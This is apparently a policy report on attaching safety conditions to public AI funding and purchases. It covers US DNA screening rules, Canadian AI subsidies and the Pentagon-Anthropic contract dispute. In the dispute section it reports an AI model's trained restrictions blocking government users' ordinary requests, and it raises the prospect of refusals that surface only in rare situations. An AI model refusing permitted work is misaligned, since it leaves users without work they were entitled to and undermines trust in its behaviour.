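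Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life science funding, and one of its laboratories could save $10,000 by using an unapproved supplier. Five years of ineligibility would cost the university $1 billion. Even if it thinks the chance of that penalty is only 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $20,000, so it should forbid the purchase. A government would rarely want to shut down a major university's research, just as Ottawa hesitates to withhold money from hospitals. But the university can comply cheaply by blocking unapproved suppliers in its ordering system, so it has little reason to bet that the government won't impose the penalty.

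The harder part may be building the system in time. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, according to a *Science* report relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but pointed out that NIST has much to do quickly and may not get the money. According to NTI, the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding." If NIST falls behind, laboratories could have too few approved suppliers, or the government could have to postpone the rule again.

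### Coverage and the private gap

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no means of enforcing this.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Mehta and Hopkins cite one expert, Rocco Casagrande, who estimates that about 75% of US life science research is federally funded. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives a matching figure for a narrower field, estimating that 25% of US human pathogen research has no federal funding. The two figures may not be independent. Neither measures DNA purchases, and drug companies are among the largest buyers, so the federally funded share of orders could be well below 75%.

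US customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to a market research firm that Mehta and Hopkins cite. If federally funded laboratories placed 75% of those orders, the purchasing rule would directly cover 23% to 30% of the world market. The rule could reach further because foreign suppliers want American customers. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, already belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen orders, though they may have had other reasons to join.

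*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some may screen without advertising it, and counting companies gives a tiny firm the same weight as a market leader. Still, the figure is far from the 2030 goal set in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers.

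Congress could close the American part of the gap by regulating suppliers directly. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules for the industry. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither is known to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

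In its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already asked OSTP to press Congress for clearer authority over suppliers. Many companies also want a law. Twist and Ginkgo, two US biotechnology firms, have endorsed screening bills, and the heads of the major AI laboratories backed GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026). Such a law would add little cost for suppliers that already screen, while making their cheaper rivals pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench large suppliers, which can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

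The European Union is considering a screening mandate for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. The mandate would apply regardless of who funded the customer.

### The NIH Guidelines

An older American rule covers some private work without a general law. In the 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) and worried that an altered microbe might escape. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for this work in 1976. The guidelines classify experiments by risk, set laboratory precautions and require each institution to have a biosafety committee review projects.

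The Guidelines have long applied to an entire institution once it receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research. If NIH funds one such project at a university and a drug company pays for another, the company's project must follow the same rules, even though it uses no public money. If the university breaks them, NIH can suspend or end its funding for all recombinant DNA research there, including for scientists who did nothing wrong.

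The Guidelines also require institutions to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. A funding condition has therefore required privately funded projects to report safety incidents for decades, although only at institutions that also take public money.

A company with no NIH support can legally ignore the Guidelines unless another rule applies. Many follow them voluntarily, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on laboratories in the city by local ordinance in 1977. Trump's May 2025 order also called for more oversight of research without federal funding. *The Executive Order that Brings Private Bioresearch Under Federal Oversight* (2025), published by Advarra, a company that sells review services, suggested that this could require biosafety committees to review private work on engineered pathogens.

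Of the two American rules, the Guidelines cover all of a funded institution's work of one kind, while the screening policy reaches the institution's suppliers. A government could combine them by requiring any hospital that accepts federal money for AI to buy only tested systems in every department, including systems bought with donations.

In Canada, La Forest's test would make such a wide condition harder to defend than one limited to what the grant buys. The purchasing requirement seems safer because the supplier can still refuse, and only the hospital that took the money faces a penalty. Quebec and Alberta could still stop their universities and other public bodies from signing.

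### What an AI equivalent would need

The first requirement is a large group of publicly funded deployers, and Canada has one in its hospitals, schools and universities. Their importance to suppliers varies widely. A company that sells AI scribes to Canadian clinics may get nearly all its income from publicly insured work. A developer whose general-purpose model serves businesses and consumers around the world might get less than 1% of its profit from Canadian hospitals, and it would pay for special tests only if they cost less than that profit.

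The scribe company also often depends on a larger developer for its underlying model. If the hospital required test results, the scribe company would have to ask the developer for some of them, and it may be too small a customer to insist. DNA suppliers usually make the product they sell, so the laboratory can make its demand directly to the manufacturer.

AI systems mostly lack a recognised test. NIST can test a DNA screening tool by giving it a set of sequences and counting how many the tool misses, and it has spent several years developing these benchmarks. An AI scribe needs a different test from a system that sorts emergency patients, and governments have not agreed on how many omitted allergies or invented symptoms would make a scribe unacceptable. Government institutes and private evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Their findings can be valuable, but they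 do not include a pass mark that a hospital purchasing officer could use.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, lets auditors certify how an organisation manages AI. A hospital could ask suppliers for this certification now. Certification shows that a supplier has procedures for dealing with risk, but a supplier with good procedures can still sell an inaccurate AI scribe.

Buyers can check attestations in a few areas. Health Canada publishes a list of licensed medical devices, so a hospital can look up AI software sold for diagnosis, and Infoway has approved some scribes. Buyers can also look for the safety frameworks that California requires the largest developers to publish, and later for the Illinois audits. But publicly funded buyers have no common list of tested AI systems.

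A government could begin before a perfect test exists by requiring suppliers to publish their test results, identify the model version they tested and promise to tell customers about serious failures. A hospital can check that a supplier has met these terms without judging whether the model is safe. The American experience suggests setting a date for outside verification at the start, because the purchasing rule still relied only on self-attestation two and a half years after OSTP published it.

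The terms also work only if suppliers fear losing the customers. A laboratory can often order the same DNA from another company next week, but a hospital that has connected an AI scribe to its patient records may need months to replace it, so the scribe's supplier has less to fear. The illustrative hospital annex partly addresses this by covering renewals as well as new purchases. The American DNA policy has a similar weakness with older equipment. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that it covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back those already in use.

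Even with all these pieces in place, the method would work better against mistakes than against deliberate misuse. If a purchasing rule covers 75% of a province's hospitals and its tests catch a faulty AI scribe, patients in those hospitals are safer whatever the other hospitals do. But a person looking for an AI model to help with an attack can choose a developer that has no public customers. Someone trying to buy dangerous DNA can likewise choose a supplier that has none, which is why NTI and many suppliers want a law that covers every supplier.

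## Canada's subsidies to AI companies: what the terms require and how much leverage they give

Ottawa already pays some Canadian AI developers directly, so it doesn't always need to work through their customers. Under its main programme for small AI firms, it asks for accounts, progress reports and proof of where the computing took place. The guides for the programme's first round did not include requirements for safety testing, outside access to models or incident reports. Ottawa could probably get the small companies that depend on its money to accept such terms, but it has almost no financial leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI.

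### New and old money in the AI for All strategy

The June 2026 strategy combines new commitments with money that Ottawa had already promised. The table sorts the main amounts in the full text of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. All amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| Purpose | Amount | New in June 2026? |
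|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the AI Compute Access Fund | $700 million | Yes |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can buy shares in AI companies | $500 million | Yes |
| Regional programmes to help businesses adopt and sell AI | $500 million | Yes |
| Health projects and health data | $400 million | Yes |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | $130 million | Yes |
| Programmes for artists and for children's digital skills | $80 million | Yes |
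| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Yes |
| AI computing capacity | More than $2 billion | No |
| Venture capital | $1.75 billion | No, from the 2025 budget |

The new commitments total about $2.36 billion. The Prime Minister of Canada presented the strategy as a five-year plan, which would average about $470 million a year. Roughly half of the new money (the first two rows) is for companies that build AI. Most of the rest is for helping people and organisations use it.

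Two separate programmes are worth $700 million each, which makes double counting easy. The older AI Compute Challenge helps pay for data centres and is part of the $2 billion that Ottawa had already committed. The other $700 million expands the Compute Access Fund. Ottawa announced this expansion in June and again on 26 November, when it reopened applications. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) puts the Fund's total at $1 billion, up from $300 million. The $118 million that the Fund has awarded to 89 firms so far comes out of the original $300 million.

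NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) reported in November that the federal budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity. That would be about 9% of the 5.5 gigawatts that the strategy had estimated commercial users in Canada would need by 2030.

The Safety Institute gets about 2% of the new money, on top of the $50 million over five years it received when it opened in November 2024. The strategy calls for it to track new risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The Institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, but a developer could agree to give it access as a term of a funding contract. The strategy also includes plans for a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme, which might eventually give hospitals the list of tested products they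 now lack. It does not state the requirements for certification.

### The Compute Access Fund's terms

The Fund pays part of a small company's cost of renting the processors used to train and run AI models. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025) sets out the terms for the first call, which closed on 31 July 2025.

Applicants had to be for-profit companies registered in Canada, with fewer than 500 full-time staff, a Canadian research team, and either revenue or a first major round of venture capital. These rules exclude Anthropic and OpenAI. They also prevent LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, from leading a project.

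A project could include between $100,000 and $5 million in computing costs for training a model, adapting an existing one or serving customers. Ottawa covered up to two-thirds of the cost if the computing took place in Canada, even in a foreign-owned data centre, and up to half if it took place abroad. In November 2026 Ottawa raised the top rate to 80% for companies using Canadian-owned providers and set the rate for all others at 50% (Nichols, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*). A company with a $1 million bill can now get $300,000 more by choosing a Canadian-owned provider. Ottawa could encourage safety in the same way, perhaps by covering an extra five percentage points of the bill for a company that has an outside evaluator test its model.

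ISED can require a company to repay all of the money, require no repayment, or waive repayment if the company meets milestones such as registering important intellectual property in Canada. Passing an agreed stage of safety testing could be another milestone.

ISED reimburses companies after they pay their bills, usually in up to four claims a year, and puts a claim on hold if documents are missing. A company must report every year on its spending and technical progress, and ISED can deny funding if it doesn't report on time. An outside auditor may check the company's financial statements, but a signature from its accountant or chief financial officer can be enough. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page also lists regular check-ins and a final report.

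The guide leaves the other consequences of default to each company's contribution agreement. Ottawa does not normally publish these agreements, so outsiders cannot rule out that one contains a safety term. Companies have little room to bargain. They get 30 business days to accept an offer and cannot reopen it by adding new benefits to the project.

ISED's *Application Guide* comes closest to setting a safety term, since it asks for a risk assessment and a description of any human review that would catch the model's mistakes. This information could help officials reject a careless proposal. But neither guide requires the company to test its model before release, let an outsider examine it or report harm afterwards.

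The Government of Canada (2026) listed "risk level" among the criteria when it announced the first 44 awards in May. That probably refers mostly to the chance that a project will fail, because the *Program Guide* describes risk in terms of a company's organisation and finances. The guide also limits eligible costs to payments to computing providers. A company could perhaps claim the processor time for a safety test, but not an outside evaluator's fee.

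### Cohere and the data centres

Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, develops language models for businesses and governments. It has received much larger offers than any firm in the Fund. In March 2025 the federal government finalised a contribution of up to $240 million, or 33% of the cost, to a $725 million computing project (Government of Canada, 2025). According to ISED's *Strategic Response Fund* statement, CoreWeave, an American cloud company, would build and run a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, with Cohere as its main tenant. This was the first award under the AI Compute Challenge, and some Canadian data centre operators objected that it helped a US rival, The Logic reported.

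ISED published a summary of the project's likely environmental and social effects because a cabinet directive requires such an assessment. The summary covers greenhouse gases, biodiversity, Indigenous rights and public opinion, but not the safety of the models Cohere would train with the new computing power. Cabinet could presumably issue a similar directive on AI safety that applied to every large AI subsidy, without a new act of Parliament.

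The second offer was an investment. On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney committed Ottawa to buying up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares, alongside Nvidia, Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Rieger's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) reported Carney as saying that Ottawa was investing on a "commercial basis" and that Cohere would stay Canadian and form research partnerships. Four days later, MobileSyrup published *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026). The investment agreement is not known to be public, so it is unclear whether those pledges are binding or whether Ottawa negotiated anything on safety.

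Buying shares gives a government different powers from making a contribution. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reported that Cohere was seeking $7 billion at a valuation of $35.7 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, $1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company, too little to control by vote whether a model is released. Ottawa would have to negotiate special rights, such as access to test results, before it paid. It may still have time to negotiate some of these rights, because Cohere (2026) had announced only an initial close of the funding round.

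Owning shares also gives Ottawa a conflict of interest, since it would profit if Cohere won customers by releasing a model quickly. A serious accident would lower the share price, but the gain from an early release is much easier to foresee. An inspector outside the department that manages the investment would help reduce this conflict.

Canada could also set terms through the new data centres. The strategy describes proposed partnerships that could supply 850 megawatts by 2030. In return for public money, an operator could agree to ask any customer renting a very large block of processors for its testing plan, much as DNA suppliers check who is ordering. This condition could apply to developers that receive no subsidy themselves, although the largest could avoid it by training their models in another country.

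### An illustrative testing clause

ISED could add safety duties to the contribution agreements it already uses. **The clause below is an illustration. Ottawa has not proposed it, and all of its figures are invented.**

1. **Trigger:** The duties apply if a company uses the Fund's money to train, adapt or run an AI system that gives medical or legal advice, decides who gets a service, controls physical equipment or helps design biological or chemical material.
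2. **Testing:** An evaluator approved by the Canadian AI Safety Institute tests the system before release, and again before any update likely to change the results. The company and the Institute agree on the test plan when the company signs.
3. **Evidence:** The company sends the Institute the evaluator's report, the exact model version and a list of the faults it has left unfixed. The evaluator can use the system freely but does not receive its source code.
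4. **Incidents:** The company reports a death, a serious injury or a near miss involving the system within 72 hours, and sends a full account within 30 days.
5. **Confidentiality:** The Institute publishes a one-page summary of each test. It keeps the rest secret unless it needs to warn another regulator or people in danger.
6. **Inspector:** The Institute can examine the company's records and repeat the tests. This right, and the company's duties, end two years after the final payment.
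7. **Remedy:** ISED holds back claims until the company complies. A company still in breach after 60 days repays half of what it has received, and one that hid an incident repays everything. Reporting an incident never costs the company money by itself.

Suppose a company uses the Fund to run a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The evaluator asks it 500 questions based on real cases and finds that it misses the warning signs of a stroke in 15 of them. The company can fix the fault and test again, or release the chatbot and disclose the fault. The clause sets no pass mark, since most uses of AI still lack one. Letting the Institute block a release would protect patients better, but would also make this small public body partly responsible for every product it allowed.

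The trigger matters because the Fund supports very different businesses. Its latest recipients include a surveillance technology company, a virtual health care platform and a firm that makes AI for regulatory work. Testing all of them for the ability to help build a biological weapon would waste money, but testing might make sense for some of the life science companies in the new call, which is open only to health and life science projects. Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund* gives the application deadline as 4 January 2027. ISED could tell applicants about the clause before it makes any offers.

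Capacity would be a problem if the Institute tried to do all the testing itself. The Fund has $882 million left, enough for about 665 more awards at the current average of $1.33 million. Testing every recipient once, at $75,000 each, would cost about $50 million, the same as the Institute's entire new budget. With the trigger, perhaps half would need a test. The Institute could more realistically approve private evaluators and recheck a sample of their work, with the Fund paying the fees.

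A fixed testing cost is hardest on the smallest projects. Suppose testing costs a firm $75,000 a year, reporting costs $25,000, and the firm values avoiding delays and disclosure at $100,000, for a total of $200,000. At the 80% rate, a firm with $100,000 in computing costs would get only $80,000, so it would refuse the money. Accepting would make sense only if its computing costs exceeded $250,000, or about $156,000 if Ottawa paid for the test.

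Trade rules should not be much of an obstacle to the clause. The World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement covers goods, and its outright bans apply to subsidies tied to exports or to buying domestic goods over imported ones, neither of which the clause requires. The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico that took effect in 2020 limits governments' ability to demand source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software. That rule probably doesn't cover a term in a voluntary subsidy, and the clause does not ask for source code anyway. An American cloud company would have more reason to complain about the 80% rate for Canadian-owned providers, though the North American agreement's chapters on services and digital trade largely exempt subsidies.

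A more serious objection is that the clause would burden small Canadian firms, while large foreign developers build the most capable models. The clause would do little to reduce the risk that one of those models helps someone carry out an attack. But a small firm's health chatbot can still injure people, whoever trained the underlying model.

### How much leverage the money gives

Quebec relies on federal transfers for about a fifth of its revenue. Relative to revenue, federal subsidies vary widely from one AI company to another.

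Anthropic's revenue was US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on a securities filing. At that rate, its annual revenue would be US$68 billion, or about C$95 billion at an assumed C$1.40 to the US dollar. If Ottawa gave Anthropic all the new money in its AI strategy, an average of C$472 million a year, the subsidy would equal about 0.5% of that revenue. The largest award now possible under the Compute Access Fund, C$4 million, equals about 22 minutes of that revenue.

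The strategy's new money is also small compared with computing costs. Fortune reported that Anthropic had about US$895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The new money, about US$1.7 billion over five years, is 0.2% of that.

A small firm with $3 million in annual revenue that spends $1 million a year on computing from a Canadian-owned provider would receive $800,000 a year from the Fund, or 27% of its revenue. That would be a generous award. The average award of $1.33 million, spread over three years, would give the same firm about $440,000 a year, or 15% of revenue. ProposalForge's *AI Compute Access Fund* tally lists the largest first-round awards at $3.4 million, close to two-thirds of the $5 million maximum.

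| Recipient | Federal money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec government, 2023–24 | Federal transfers | Provincial revenue | 21% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All new strategy money, C$472 million a year | Revenue at its third-quarter rate, about C$95 billion a year | 0.5% |
| Cohere, 2025 | Contribution of up to C$240 million | Cost of the computing project, C$725 million | 33% |
| Cohere, 2026 | Share purchase of up to C$1.6 billion | Target for the funding round, C$7 billion | 23% |
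| Small firm, invented | C$800,000 a year | Revenue of C$3 million a year | 27% |

These shares are only a rough guide to leverage, because leverage also depends on whether the recipient could find the money elsewhere. Quebec can get a health transfer only from the federal government. A young company might find another investor, but it would have to give up equity, which the Fund does not take.

In the small-firm example, the testing clause costs $200,000 a year and the subsidy is worth $800,000, so Ottawa has $600,000 of leverage. While the payments continue, a firm that stopped complying would save $50,000 a quarter but risk losing a quarterly claim of $200,000. It would keep complying if it thought the chance of losing the claim was above 25%.

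The repayment clause is weaker after the last payment. By then the firm has received $2.4 million over three years and faces two more years of duties costing a total of $400,000. Repaying half the money would cost it $1.2 million, so it has reason to comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 33%. If the clause demanded only a fifth of the money back, the chance would have to be above 83%. Even the larger penalty would do little to deter a start-up that had run out of cash, so ISED might do better to hold back part of the final claim until the duties end.

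Cohere falls in between. Ottawa had considerable leverage when it negotiated its C$240 million contribution to the company. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing The Information, said Cohere expected to be earning more than US$200 million a year by the end of 2025. The contribution was worth about 86% of a year's revenue at that rate, and Cohere has probably grown since.

The share purchase gives Ottawa less leverage than its size suggests. Cohere gives up shares in return, so refusing the money would cost it only the difference between Ottawa's price and the next investor's. If Cohere had to sell the same shares for 5% less, it would lose $80 million. It also has other willing investors, including Schwarz Group, which had already committed US$600 million in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). Still, $80 million would probably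 cover outside testing of Cohere's main models for years.

Ottawa's leverage also depends on whether it would really give up a deal. The strategy calls Canadian foundation models "strategic assets" and aims to keep them in the country. Cohere's executives could reasonably doubt that Carney would abandon the investment over a testing clause, much as Ontario could doubt that Ottawa would let its child care agreement lapse. A small firm lacks this protection because ISED can give the money to another applicant.

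### What companies promised without subsidies

Ottawa obtained broader safety promises through a voluntary code that offered no money. François-Philippe Champagne launched it in September 2023, while Parliament was considering AIDA, for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Developers of systems for public use promised to have outsiders audit those systems before release, to look for weaknesses by attacking the systems themselves, and to keep a database of incidents.

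Cohere was among the first to sign the code, but the largest American developers were not. The code has no inspector or penalty, and a company can keep its incident database private. But the code does make a funding clause easier to defend, because Cohere has already promised an audit before release and could hardly object in principle to a binding one.

OpenAI made its commitments under much greater public pressure. After the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the public learned that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous year over violent content without telling the police. Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. The company then promised to change how it decides when to alert police and to set up a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

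These promises concern dangerous users and do not require OpenAI to test a new model or tell Ottawa about other kinds of failure. OpenAI can also change its policy again without breaking a contract. But Ottawa did get the promises, mainly because of public anger and the threat of legislation, and no Canadian subsidy could have persuaded OpenAI to make them. Bill C-34, which the government introduced four months after the shooting, would place some binding duties on chatbot companies.

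## United States government purchasing: what happens when a developer refuses the terms

The US government can influence the largest AI developers in a way that Ottawa's subsidies cannot, because it is also their customer. A purchase contract attaches terms to public money, as a grant does, but the government gets a product in return and may specify what it wants. If the tax agency buys a chatbot, it can require accurate answers in Spanish without intruding on anyone's freedom. The harder cases arise when the government tries to control what the company sells to others, or punishes it for declining the sale. In 2026 the defence department tried to punish Anthropic after it refused to allow two uses of Claude, its family of AI models.

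### The federal rules for buying AI

The main civilian rules are in two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under M-25-21, an agency must test any "high-impact" AI system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. High-impact systems include those that help decide who gets benefits or medical care. The agency, as the deployer, is responsible for these duties but needs the supplier's help to carry them out. M-25-22 therefore requires agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they buy. It also bars suppliers from training their public models on non-public government data without consent. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

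President Trump added terms on model behaviour in July 2025 with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

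OMB's December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, applies these principles mostly by requiring documentation. A supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. A supplier that doesn't fix a violation can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing its model.

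These duties apply to the product the government buys, and in his order Trump expressed reluctance to regulate models in the private market. A developer can easily give a federal edition its own standing instructions, but training a separate model is expensive, so a demand about training could still change the version everyone uses.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, proposed a clause that would have required suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours and to let agencies use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The reporting requirement resembles the incident reporting that safety advocates want, but the requirement to allow any lawful use would override limits that a developer had set for safety reasons.

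### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had already adopted the second idea. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every one of its contracts for AI services. Anthropic was resisting similar wording at the time. The negotiations are unusually well documented because Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

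Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software chooses a target and fires without a human decision. Lin found that these limits existed only in the written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

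In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not adequately protect Americans.

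The department answered that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department could call the company to request an exception. A commander could hardly depend on that during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026) defended the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

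The two sides would normally have parted at this point, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On 24 February, Hegseth told him that the department had many others to choose from, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

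Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days.

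The formal designations, dated 3 March, were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement because they covered only the department's own contracts and subcontracts. Even so, no American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Talks continued on 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

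### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in August. In September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
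| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: court blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The wording of the statutes partly explains the difference. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition under § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems. The other statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic might do so.

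The two courts also saw the technical risk differently. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Each new model also goes through security tests before the department uses it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one of those cases, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

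Both accounts can be true. The copy of Claude on a military server stays the same, but Anthropic decides how to train the next model. The department's tests would easily catch a model that refused routine requests, but might miss one that refused only in a rare battlefield situation.

The courts disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. She also thought Hegseth's threats were inconsistent, since using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

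Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote in an opinion quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department had signed the $200 million contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons. The department acted only when Amodei refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech question.

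The timeline is good evidence that the department stopped buying Claude because of the contract dispute. It is weaker evidence that the dispute led to the threat to cut Anthropic off from companies whose work for the military had nothing to do with Claude. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the department could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin also said the department was free to choose its suppliers.

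For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's separate order against the broader measures. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

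### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February. A developer with that many other customers can turn down almost any single agency.

The threatened boycott gave the department much more leverage than its purchases did. Amazon and Google both work for the military, and they also supply Anthropic with computing power and sell access to Claude. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full boycott would have cost Anthropic $5 billion a year. Even if the company saw only a 10% chance of that, the expected loss would have been $500 million a year, five times the most it could earn from the contract.

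Anthropic refused anyway. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic's revenue has since grown to nearly five times its February rate, so the dispute did not cripple it.

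But Lin had blocked the broadest measures less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then removed the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. Nobody knows what a lasting boycott would have done. A smaller developer that sold mostly to defence contractors might have had to give in before any court ruled.

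The department also had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break, so the military still had access to AI after losing Anthropic as a supplier. If several developers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had much less bargaining power.

In 2026 the government used this pressure to remove a developer's safety limits, but a future government could use it to promote safety, for example by excluding any developer that refused outside testing. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government would still have to show a risk to its own systems, but a developer's refusal to let anyone test its model would be fairly good evidence of one. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk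 Ban*.

### The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions

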